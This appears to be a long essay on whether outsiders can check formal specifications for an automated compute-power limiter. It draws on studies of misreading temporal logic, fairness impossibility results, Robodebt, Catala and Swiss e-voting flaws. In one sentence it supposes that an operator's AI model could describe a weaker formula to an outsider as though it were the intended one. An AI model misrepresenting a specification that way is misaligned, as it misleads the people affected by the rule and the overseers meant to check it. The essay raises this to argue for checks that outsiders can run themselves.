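Enforcement rules usually begin as law, which is less precise than mathematics. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 small teams to turn part of the American bankruptcy code into software that tells users how the law applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert. Most of the resulting programs gave incorrect advice and made the law stricter than it is, even when a legal expert had helped. The participants did not notice their errors. They were students working on a short task, so a regulator with more time would probably do better. However, Escher and colleagues note that many real legal programs also come from rushed teams without training in both fields.

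People can also interpret simple numerical rules differently. The Uehiro blog at Oxford describes an experiment in which 52 programmers separately automated the enforcement of a speed limit, all using the same record of a car's speed during an hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The limiter's rule is ambiguous in a similar way. If a site exceeds its limit for three hours but dips below it for one second in the middle, a regulator has to decide whether to count one violation or two.

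### Studies of people reading formulas

Specifications like line (1) often use temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. Its best-known form, linear temporal logic or LTL, adds a few operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand LTL. They collected common mistakes from a class of 90 students, then tested 57 more students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their thinking aloud.

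The two later groups of students got 23 and 24 per cent of the answers wrong when they translated formulas into English, and the researchers got 15 per cent wrong. Writing formulas was harder, with both groups of students getting 47 per cent wrong and the researchers 28 per cent. The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". A formula without it applies only to the first moment, so line (1) would restrict the limiter for one second after it started and then permit any cut.

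Many readers misunderstood "until" in LTL. The LTL version of "the power stays off until an inspector restores it" guarantees that an inspector will eventually restore it, but the English sentence does not. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 overlooked this guarantee when they read a formula.

A researcher who has a 15 per cent chance of misreading each of the limiter's three lines will understand all three only 61 per cent of the time (0.85³), if the mistakes are independent. The true figure is probably higher, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already caused confusion. Asking more readers would help less than one might hope, because many people share the same misconceptions. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* describes five later surveys that the same group ran over three years, which again found mistakes even among experts.

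In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) set a task closer to what outsiders have to do. They showed 62 adults a game of capture the flag on a grid and a formula that restricted the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy the formula or some plan satisfying it would lose. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

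Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the possible cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to answer "valid", and usually missed the formulas that allowed blue to lose. For the limiter, the same mistake would mean approving a specification that permits what people wanted to forbid. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

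The formulas contained up to 49 symbols, and most participants had learned the notation only minutes earlier, so an owner who has money at stake and pays an expert should do better. But Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that said people can interpret formal specifications, and none had tested this on anyone besides its own authors.

### Asking people about examples

People may find it easier to judge a particular case than a formula. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK on this idea, and tested it in controlled studies published in 2026. It works as follows:

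1. An AI model turns an English description into several candidate formulas, usually about four.
2. The tool finds concrete examples on which the candidates disagree.
3. The user accepts or rejects each example.
4. The tool drops a candidate after two answers that contradict it, and continues until at most one is left.

The second step needs no AI. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence of events and accepts or rejects it. The software runs two automata side by side and looks for a sequence that exactly one accepts. If no such sequence exists, the formulas are equivalent. The automata would be enormous for an hour of one-second readings, but a scaled-down example shows the same difference. The sequence high, high, low, high satisfies "three high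 readings among the last six" but not "three high readings in a row".

Suppose a third candidate for the limiter allows a cut when the average reading over the last ten minutes exceeds the limit. The table lists three meter traces, each ending with a cut. The site stayed below its limit for the rest of the hour.

| Meter trace before the cut | Ten minutes without a break | Ten minutes in the hour | Ten-minute average |
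|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes at 110% of the limit | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Six two-minute peaks at 110%, with eight minutes at 80% between peaks | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Five minutes at 150%, then five at 60% | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

An owner who would accept only the first cut has chosen line (1) without reading any symbols. If the published formula gives a different answer from his on any row, he knows that either he has misunderstood it or the regulator has made a mistake.

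Prasad and colleagues found that PICK made users significantly more accurate with access-control policies and with regular expressions (patterns for matching text). In linear temporal logic (LTL), novices using PICK did as well as people trained in the field. This is the most encouraging evidence for outsiders, but a tool can only distinguish between the candidate specifications it has. If every candidate treats a broken meter the same way, no example will show that the regulator wanted something else.

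Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research reports a similar effect for ordinary programs in *Intent Formalization* (2026). The paper argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so tools should get as much information as possible from each question they ask. One tool, TiCoder, shows programmers test cases on which candidate programs disagree. For a request to find the elements that two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems.

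### Testing a specification for gaps

Examples can also measure how much a specification leaves open. Lahiri describes a method that starts from correct pairs of inputs and outputs. A sound specification accepts all of them. The software then changes the outputs to wrong ones and counts how many the specification rejects:

completeness = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried

This exposed a flaw in a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. A result that is an empty list always satisfies that, just as a limiter that never cuts the power satisfies lines (1) and (2).

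Without line (3), the limiter's specification would do equally badly. Suppose a meter trace stays above the limit for two hours. The limiter could go wrong in three ways: it cuts the power after one minute, never cuts it, or cuts it on time but restores it after 30 hours. Lines (1) and (2) reject the first and the last, so their completeness is two-thirds. Adding line (3), which requires a cut after an hour, raises it to 1. The score covers only the mistakes on the list, so owners, neighbours and rival states should all be able to add their own.

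*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested whether such mistakes still show after requirements are translated into formulas. The researchers rewrote each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine to contain a plausible fault, such as a changed threshold, and had an AI system translate the result. Comparing these formulas with those from the original requirements revealed all 34 faults in limits, all 24 in changes of operating mode and both in false alarms. However, the comparison needs a correct original, which an outsider may not have.

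### Independent translations

Without a trusted original, the regulator, the owners and a foreign inspectorate could each commission their own translation of the English rule and compare the results. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes software that compares several AI-written translations. For each translation, the software produces traces that only that translation accepts, and traces that it rejects but another accepts.

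Disagreement between translations shows where the rule is unclear. Agreement is weaker evidence because similar models may make the same mistake. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports that AI translators sometimes omit part of a sentence or fit the formula only to common cases. It also notes that an ambiguous sentence may have no single correct formula, in which case the regulator has to rewrite the sentence.

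### Explanations and review

Most people would find an English translation of the formula more convenient. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) describes how to produce one with fixed rules, which avoids the risk of a language model adding content that isn't in the formula. But Siu and colleagues gave participants some formulas as indented English text and others as decision trees, and neither format significantly improved accuracy. The participants could read the words but still had trouble working out what the rule allowed.

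An AI model could also explain the consequences, but there is little direct evidence that this helps people judge a specification. In a related human trial in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), AI-written explanations of a strategy for choosing informative examples did not improve people's ability to choose them. An operator's AI model could also describe (1′) to an outsider as though it were (1), so traces that the outsider can run through the published formula himself would be safer.

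In the discussion of his 2022 plan, davidad raised the objection that people judge formal statements badly "even when they're only a few hundred lines long". He hoped that the best formal descriptions would be surprisingly short. He also said that at Google, at least three people had reviewed each of several billion lines of code. He expected AI assistants to help, but warned that reading their output could not replace understanding the formal text, because that output was often untruthful.

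AI models have improved a lot since then, which strengthens his case for using them to look for gaps and awkward examples. The comparison with Google is less convincing. Google's reviewers work for the same company and can correct a program after it goes wrong, whereas the limiter's outsiders have conflicting interests and may already have lost their power. Expert reviewers also miss errors. The automated tests Lahiri describes found three specifications that human reviewers had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

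A regulator could reduce the risk by publishing the formula with a set of meter traces, each marked "allowed" or "forbidden", and inviting objections before the limiter goes into service. Some objections will come from people who understand the formula but disagree about whether it is fair. The owner of the site with the cooling pumps may insist that the second trace in the table should be forbidden, while his neighbours, who share an overloaded power line with him, insist that it should be allowed.

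## Fairness theorems and administrative cases: whether the specification is fair

People in disputes like the one between the owner with the cooling pumps and his neighbours often also worry that the operator applies one rule to them and another to his friends. A proof can help with that worry, though no proof can settle the dispute itself.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, use the term "procedural regularity" for decisions that an authority makes under announced rules which it applies consistently in each case. They describe how an authority can demonstrate this even when it has to keep the rule or people's data secret. The method combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, like the earlier scheme for proving an AI model's outputs, but the inputs and outcomes can stay secret too:

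1. Before it decides any case, the authority publishes a commitment, A, to its decision rule.
2. For each case, it publishes a commitment, B, to the inputs and another, C, to the outcome.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the outcome in C.
4. Anyone can check the proofs and confirm that A is the same in every case. If somebody challenges a decision, a court can order the authority to reveal the rule and the inputs, and can compare them with the commitments.

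The timing of step 1 matters because a corrupt tax office that wanted to audit a particular person could otherwise guess what her tax return would contain and write a rule to catch it. Step 3 matters because, without the proof, an authority could commit to gibberish and nobody would find out until a court asked to see the contents.

Cheating is easier to hide when decisions are random. The United States awards about 50,000 visas a year by lottery. Some applicants suspect that the government picks the winners, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who think they earned the visa by helping the Americans. The lottery's software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it. Kroll and colleagues propose calculating every random choice from one short number, called a seed. The State Department would commit to part of the seed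 in advance, and the rest would come from a public ceremony, so the department could not control the result. The department could still enter invented applicants and give their winning places to people it favours. Preventing that requires further techniques from research on voting.

A regulator could use the same method to choose sites for the random inspections suggested two sections ago. An owner inspected twice in a row could then confirm that both selections were random.

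The method can also prove some facts about the rule itself. An authority can prove that a decision would have been the same if the applicant had been a man instead of a woman, and the limiter's operator could prove that changing the company's name would not change the outcome. But a rule can single out a person or company without naming them. If the regulator gave generous limits to every site built before 2015, and one company owned all of those sites, the rule would still pass the name-change test.

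A consistently applied rule can also be seriously unjust. If a rule cut off every foreign-owned site, the operator could prove that it applied the rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues write that a verified program may still follow a specification that is unlawful, socially unacceptable or bad policy.

### When two standards of fairness conflict

A regulator trying to write fairness into the specification would have to define it, and a dispute over a program called COMPAS shows why that is difficult. Some American courts use COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

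Both sides were right about the facts. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that one fact follows from the other whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. In ProPublica's Florida data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

Her formula works for any detector. Let p be the share of a group that breaks the rule, V the share of alarms that are right, and D the share of violators that the detector catches. The false alarm rate F, meaning the share of innocent members who set off an alarm, is

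F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × D

In a group of N sites, the detector catches D·p·N violators. These make up a share V of all alarms, so there are D·p·N × (1 − V)/V false alarms. Dividing that number by the number of innocent sites, (1 − p)·N, gives F.

Suppose an AI model looks for sites that are secretly training dangerous models. Suppose also that 80 per cent of its alarms are correct and that it catches 80 per cent of violators, both among small companies and among large ones.

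| | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violators | 200 (20%) | 50 (5%) |
| Violators caught | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 40 | 10 |
| Innocent sites | 800 | 950 |
| False alarm rate | 5% | about 1% |

An innocent small company is nearly five times as likely to face a false alarm as an innocent large one. Its owner can fairly complain that he has done nothing to deserve this, though the regulator can fairly answer that an alarm is equally likely to be correct whatever the company's size. If the regulator raised the false-alarm rate for large companies to 5 per cent, while still catching 80 per cent of their violators, the detector would raise about 48 false alarms at large companies for every 40 correct ones. Inspectors would then have good reason to take those alarms less seriously than alarms at small companies.

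Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for detectors that give each case a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- Among the members of each group who receive a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent should really be violators, and likewise for every other score.
- Innocent members of both groups should have the same average score.
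- Violators in both groups should have the same average score.

A method can meet all three only if it predicts every case perfectly or if the two groups contain the same share of violators. It can meet them approximately only if the data come close to one of those two situations. The theorem also covers human judges, so replacing the AI model with a panel of inspectors would not avoid it.

Line (1) of the limiter's rule avoids the conflict because the gatekeeper can tell for certain whether the line's condition holds, which amounts to perfect prediction. The conflict arises when the limiter has to infer something it cannot measure, such as what a site's computers are working on.

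The conflict matters less when detectors are better. If 99 per cent of a detector's alarms are correct and it catches 99 per cent of violators, the false alarm rates in the example fall to 0.25 and 0.05 per cent. The ratio between them stays the same, but the gap shrinks from about four percentage points to 0.2.

The harm from unequal error rates also depends on what an alarm leads to. Chouldechova calculates how unequal error rates turn into unequal penalties. If the detector judges every site once a month and each alarm cuts a site's power for 24 hours, an innocent small company loses an average of 1.2 hours of power a month and an innocent large one about 15 minutes. If an alarm leads only to a short visit from an inspector, the same error rates do much less harm, and a regulator might reasonably care more about equally reliable alarms than about equal error rates.

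An operator could publish a proof that its detector met either standard on a given set of past cases, but the proof could not show which standard the regulator should have chosen. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend how to resolve the conflict.

The proof would also depend on the record of who broke the rule. Suppose 20 per cent of both small and large companies are violators, but inspectors have visited every small company and only a quarter of the large ones. If the record counts a company as innocent unless an inspector caught it, it will show violation rates of 20 per cent for small companies and 5 per cent for large ones, as in the table. Kroll and colleagues describe the same danger in policing, where software that learns from a record of past stops may send officers back to the groups they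 already stopped too often.

### Robodebt

Governments have already automated enforcement on a large scale, mostly in tax and welfare. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt looked for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. If the result was more than she had reported for a fortnight in which she received benefits, the scheme required her to explain. If she could not show that her report was correct, it demanded repayment.

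In logic, let a be her income for the year and r(f) the income she reported for fortnight f, and let E(f) mean that she gave satisfactory evidence for that fortnight:

∀f: (a/26 > r(f) ∧ ¬E(f)) → Debt(f)

Suppose a student earns 26,000 Australian dollars in half a year of work, then returns to her course and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she earned nothing in those fortnights. Her earnings average 1,000 dollars a fortnight over the whole year, so the system counts 1,000 dollars of unreported income in each fortnight she claimed. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the scheme, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, especially students. The demands went back as far as 2010–11, so some people had to find very old payslips to prove their innocence.

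Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia recorded the government's admission that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaged income. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives a higher count of 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the court noted many documented deaths connected to the debts and approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from 2021.

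The scheme took years to stop, although people inside the government knew of the problem before it began. In late 2014, lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the law would need to change. The proposal sent to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Once the scheme was running, a tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases, and by the end of 2016 critics were attacking it in public.

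The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, then opened an inquiry and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled him. The scheme continued until November 2019, shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful.

A checked proof would not have stopped Robodebt, because the formula above is easy to implement and the department could have attached a valid certificate to every demand. Publishing the formula might have helped, because "a/26" makes the averaging obvious. If the formula had been attached to the proposal in early 2015, it would have been hard to tell Cabinet that nothing was changing. According to the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, officials gave the Ombudsman the false impression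 that they had revised their use of averaging after the lawyers' warning. A public log of versions would have made it harder to mislead him, because it would have shown no such revision.

After 2016, though, publication would probably have changed little. Anyone who followed the news could know about the averaging by then, and the scheme still lasted almost three more years. The public still could not see the legal advice and could not easily find the tribunal's decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the rules and algorithms of automated systems so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended attaching legal advice to proposals for Cabinet and publishing tribunal decisions that settle important points of law.

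Robodebt broke the law, so someone who compared the formula with the statute could have found the fault. The fault in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was harder to find this way. For years the Dutch tax authority made parents repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, such as failing to pay part of their own share of the costs. The country's highest administrative court held that the law required this, until it changed its interpretation in October 2019. The policy ruined thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Before October 2019, a proof that the authority's software followed the law as judges read it could have been correct.

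### Turning statutes into code

Catala is a programming language for writing laws as programs. Lawyers and programmers work together to write the code for each article of a statute directly beneath its text, so that a lawyer can compare the two. Someone writing Robodebt this way would have found no article in the statute to put above "a/26".

*Catala* (2021) reports a test on French family benefits, whose conditions lawmakers have amended regularly for almost a century. The rules fill 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. The program encoding them has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Close inspection also revealed a discrepancy with OpenFisca, an existing program that calculates French taxes and benefits.

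Statutes often state a general rule in one place and exceptions in others, and Catala's programs have the same structure. If two exceptions apply to the same case and give different answers, and neither has priority, the program stops and reports a conflict. Suppose one clause of the limiter's rule exempts sites that run hospital systems, and another lets the regulator cut any site during a grid emergency. Someone has to decide whether the regulator can cut a hospital's site in an emergency, and a programmer should not make that decision alone.

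Laws can be ambiguous even about dates. A law may grant a benefit one month after some event, but it rarely says which day is one month after 31 January. The last day of February and the first day of March are both defensible. Members of the Catala project have built a tool that looks for places where this choice would change the result, so that lawyers can decide which date applies.

Lawmakers sometimes leave a rule vague on purpose. Kroll and colleagues give three reasons: lawmakers may be unable to agree, may not know what circumstances will arise, or may want to see how different approaches work. Judges and officials then fill in the details case by case, but when software makes the decisions, a programmer may fill in the details for everyone at once. Voters cannot easily hold her to account, and she may not realise that she is answering a legal question. Catala's method at least brings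 the question to a lawyer, though a lawyer has less authority to answer it than a court or a parliament.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought no amount of careful drafting could remove this problem. His standard example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty the "open texture" of rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he traced it to two human limitations. We cannot foresee every combination of facts, and we do not know exactly what we want in cases we have never considered. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they had not considered how much quiet they would give up to let children enjoy their toy cars.

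Line (1) gives a definite answer for every series of readings, so it also decides cases its authors never thought about. Suppose a fire destroys a data centre that handles emergency calls, and a neighbouring site takes over the work. The neighbour's power rises above its limit, and after an hour line (3) requires the limiter to cut it off. The regulator would certainly have wanted an exception, had anyone thought of it. An official applying an English rule could see the problem and refuse to act, but the gatekeeper's proof guarantees that it will cut the power.

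Robodebt was rigid in the same way. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission's description of a system "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". A person reading the student's file might have noticed that she had stopped working when term began.

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions. Rules tell people in advance what will happen to them, while standards leave room for the unexpected. Kroll and colleagues suggest placing narrow, provable rules inside a broader standard, and leaving the final judgement about fairness to people who review decisions afterwards. The limiter could do this by giving owners an appeal:

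(4) ∀t: Upheld(t) → (∃u from t to t + 1 h: Restore(u))

Here Upheld(t) means that the gatekeeper receives an appeal panel's signed decision in the owner's favour at time t. As with the inspector's signature, a proof can guarantee that the limiter obeys the panel, but not that the panel decides well.

Adding the line also creates a conflict with line (3). If the neighbouring site is still handling emergency calls an hour after its power returns, line (3) will require another cut. The regulator has to decide how long the panel's decision lasts. It also has to make the panel fast, because line (2) restores the power within 24 hours anyway, so a week-long appeal would come too late to help.

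Discretion also has drawbacks. Outsiders have to trust the panel, which may favour people it knows, and an owner who is training a dangerous model can appeal too. Letting appeals shorten a power cut but never delay one would limit the damage, although a corrupt panel could still restore that owner's power within the hour.

Individual appeals may also leave a bad rule in place. Many people won their cases against Robodebt, but the government kept using averaging against everyone else. Carney argues that Australia's reforms since then have restored ways for individuals to correct decisions but have done too little about harm caused by a system's design. For the limiter, the regulator could publish every successful appeal and be required either to change the specification in response or to explain why not. Kroll and colleagues suggest giving software an expiry date so that somebody has to reconsider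 it periodically, though they concede that such dates do not always lead to real reconsideration.

### What critics gain from an open rule

Defenders of formal specifications can answer much of this by pointing out that the alternative to an explicit rule is often an official whose reasons nobody can see. An inspector who decides by instinct which sites to cut off may treat small companies unfairly for years without anyone, including himself, being able to show it. ProPublica could measure COMPAS's errors because the program had given every defendant a score. Researchers then worked out why the two standards conflict, and people could argue about which one they preferred. With an open specification, the owner with the cooling pumps can point to "10 minutes in total" and demand that it be changed to "10 minutes without a break". He can also run last year's readings through both versions and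 show how often each would have cut him off.

He loses this advantage if the operator keeps the rule secret and proves only that it applied the rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues defend secrecy in some cases, because tax cheats who knew what triggers an audit would avoid triggering one, just as a site's owner can exploit the limiter's ten-minute count. But outsiders who cannot see a rule cannot argue that it is unfair. A regulator could reveal the rule to a court or a few trusted experts, but everyone else would have to rely on their judgement. Alternatively, it could publish the rule and keep only the inspection schedule secret, which seems better wherever random inspections can catch most of the people who exploit the rule.

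People may also see what to contest in a specification and still be unable to change it. Critics of Robodebt knew what was wrong, and many of the people it harmed were poor and depended on the department that was pursuing them. The second *Safeguarded AI* thesis treats this as an unsolved problem. Ammann wants specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", and institutions that people can hold to account and challenge. She wants research on how groups with different interests could deliberate about acceptable risks, and on how to combine their preferences without knowing them exactly. This aim goes back to the bargaining among stakeholders in davidad's original plan.

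It is hard to test whether a specification meets that aim, because the aim concerns what people would think after reflecting in a way they have not yet done. People may reflect carefully and still disagree. The owners of small and large companies could all fully understand Chouldechova's formula and still prefer the standard that costs them less. Within one country, a parliament can choose between the standards, and the losers can try to win the next election. If the limiter enforces a treaty, the affected publics include the citizens of rival states, who share no parliament and have no vote on who runs the system.

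## Historical cases: what public checking did for trust in elections, arms control and smart contracts

Outsiders without a vote have to rely largely on what they can check. Election officials, weapons inspectors and software developers have all tried to win sceptics' trust by letting them check for themselves, with mixed results.

### Swiss internet voting

Swiss Post, the national postal company, offers cantons an internet voting system. Four cantons had used the first version, made by Scytl, since 2016. In 2018 Swiss Post proposed a new version that would be open to a canton's whole electorate and supply mathematical proofs that the count was correct. Swiss law required a system of that size to undergo a public review, in which anyone could examine the source code and publish what they found.

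*How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, explains what the system was supposed to guarantee. Each voter received a paper sheet by post with a secret code for every possible answer. After she voted, her screen showed the codes for the answers that the servers had received, and she compared them with her sheet. If a virus had changed her vote, the codes should not have matched. Later the servers shuffled the encrypted votes, so that nobody could link a vote to a voter, and decrypted them. They attached zero-knowledge proofs that neither step had altered any votes.

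Haines and colleagues found six attacks, three on the voter's check and three on the proofs of the count. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n’est pas une preuve*, had published the first of them that March. It concerned commitments, the strings that are supposed to stop a server from changing its story later. In simplified form, a server commits to a number m by choosing a random r and publishing

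C = Gᵐ · Hʳ

where G and H are public numbers. This works only if the server does not know how G and H are related. If it knows a number t such that H = Gᵗ, then C equals G to the power m + t·r, and any other pair with the same total fits equally well. With t = 5, for example, m = 3 and r = 4 give 23, but so do m = 8 and r = 3. The server can swap 3 for 8 and still pass the check. Swiss Post's system gave no evidence of how it had chosen such numbers, so auditors could not rule out that a server knew t and had changed votes.

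Another attack relied on a value missing from a calculation. The voter's device had to prove that it had raised a number E, part of her encrypted vote, to a secret power k to obtain a number F. It chose a random a, computed B = Eᵃ, and derived a challenge c by taking the fingerprint of B, F and some other values. It then answered with z = a + c·k, and the servers checked that

Eᶻ = B · Fᶜ.

An honest device passes because both sides equal E to the power a + c·k. But the fingerprint did not include E, so a malicious device could choose B and F, compute c and z, and then work out an E that satisfied the equation. It could submit a nonsense vote while showing the voter the codes she expected, and the servers would find the vote invalid after decrypting it.

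The designers had borrowed a method with a valid security proof, but that proof assumed that a cheater could not choose the statement being proved. The system's security report also contained a version of the decryption proof that appears correct, but the specification and the software used a different, faulty version, so the running system was not the one that had been proved secure.

Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System* reports that Scytl confirmed the flaws, Swiss Post suspended its system, and in June the Swiss government postponed making internet voting a regular option. One of the flaws had also been in the first version, which the authorities had certified for use by up to half of voters. Public checking therefore succeeded in a sense, by removing some unwarranted trust in the system. It worked partly because the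 researchers avoided Swiss Post's terms by using copies of the code that were circulating online. Official access required agreeing not to publish a flaw until 45 days after the last exchange about it.

Swiss Post then took over the development, published the new code and began paying outsiders who found faults. The Federal Chancellery records that the government licensed new trials in 2023 in Basel-Stadt, St Gallen, Thurgau and Graubünden. Inside IT's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026) reports that more than twice as many people took part in the 2026 public test as the year before, and that none broke into the electronic ballot box. According to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026), participants reported six weaknesses, none critical, and earned 38,000 francs. Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities*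 (2026) adds that one weakness was high-risk.

A proof that a count is correct does not guarantee that the votes can be counted. In the worst recent failure, in March 2026, Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 electronic votes because all the keys to the electronic ballot box failed, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). The canton blamed its own handling of the keys, not Swiss Post's system. Swissinfo also reported that prosecutors had an initial suspicion of electoral fraud and that the canton suspended its e-voting trial until the end of the year. An outside security researcher used the published specification to investigate what the three USB sticks with the keys had contained (Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026)). This helped people understand the failure but could not recover the votes.

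Some trust has returned, at least among officials. After the Basel failure, Neuchâtel said it wanted to use Swiss Post's system in November 2026 if the federal government agreed (Netzwoche's *Neuenburg plant E-Voting-Comeback* (2026)), and Geneva decided to resume trials from June 2027 (Netzwoche's *Genf steht vor E-Voting-Comeback* (2026)). The telecoms company Swisscom will run part of the system from 2028 (Inside IT's *E-Voting* (2026)). If Swisscom takes over some of the servers, this could strengthen the system's guarantees, which depend on at least one server in each group being honest.

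### The German court's objection

According to the Library of Congress (2009), about two million Germans in 39 voting districts voted on computers in the 2005 federal election. Nobody had published the machines' source code or the official test reports. In 2006 German and Dutch activists took apart a similar Dutch model and figured out how it worked. They found that a person with brief training could, in under five minutes, replace the part that stored its software.

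Two voters challenged the use of the voting machines, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled in their favour but let the election result stand. The court held that every citizen must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without any special prior technical knowledge". It found that publishing the source code would contribute little, because only specialists can evaluate it, and they do so long before anyone votes. It also found that official tests and seals could not make up for citizens' inability to check the election themselves. The judges were especially worried that a single fault in a program could affect every machine that runs it, whereas falsifying paper ballots on a large scale takes a lot of work and risks discovery.

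The court did not ban voting computers. It said a machine could, for example, print a paper record for the voter to check and officials to recount. It left open whether other technical methods would also be enough.

A proof about the power limiter would fail this test, since an owner without training can neither read it nor judge the program that checked it. The court based its standard on the special role of elections, in which citizens hand power to the state, and even for elections it accepted postal voting, which the public cannot watch. Few people would demand that tax software meet this standard, but tax officials answer to a government that the taxpayers elected. An international limiter would not be accountable to voters in this way, which is a reason to hold it to a stricter standard than tax software.

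### Checking the result instead of the program

In 2006, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and the computer scientist John Wack proposed a way to avoid having to trust voting software. They called a voting system "software-independent" if an unnoticed mistake or malicious change in its software cannot alter the outcome without leaving evidence. A system that scans paper ballots meets this definition as long as people keep the ballots safe and compare enough of them with the machine's result.

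Auditors can check a reported election result against a small sample of paper ballots. Suppose the scanners report that candidate A beat candidate B by 55 to 45 per cent. Auditors draw ballots at random and keep a running score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (0.55/0.5) for each ballot for A and by 0.9 (0.45/0.5) for each ballot for B. When the score reaches 20, they accept the result. If A did not win, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the reported result is accurate, the auditors need about 600 ballots on average, whether 100,000 people voted or 100 million. If the score stays low, they count every ballot by hand. The auditors never examine the software, and a citizen with a calculator can follow what they do.

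Checking an election result against paper ballots depends on those ballots being accurate. In a 2020 study, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues had 241 people vote on machines that secretly changed one choice on each printed ballot. Voters could have caught the change by reading the printout, but without prompting, only about 40 per cent looked at it and about 7 per cent reported the error to a poll worker.

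The limiter could be software-independent for lines (1) and (2). The owner and the regulator could each seal a second meter at the site and compare its readings with every cut. If the limiter cut the power without ten minutes of excess, the meters would show it, whichever program the limiter was running. The weakness of attestation against a determined operator would then matter less. However, the meters would reveal a wrongful cut only after the owner had lost power, whereas election officials can correct a result before the winner takes office. The method also fails for a rule against training dangerous models, because no second meter records what a site's computers were doing.

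### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

Arms control treaties have mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than warheads. If a treaty limited warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its secret design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a sealed device that measures the object's radiation and shows only a green or red light. The host country worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green.

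Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a different method in 2014. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof to physics, so that the measurement never records the secret. Inspectors first need one warhead that they believe is real, which they could pick at random from a deployed missile. This is the template. They then want to know whether a second object is identical:

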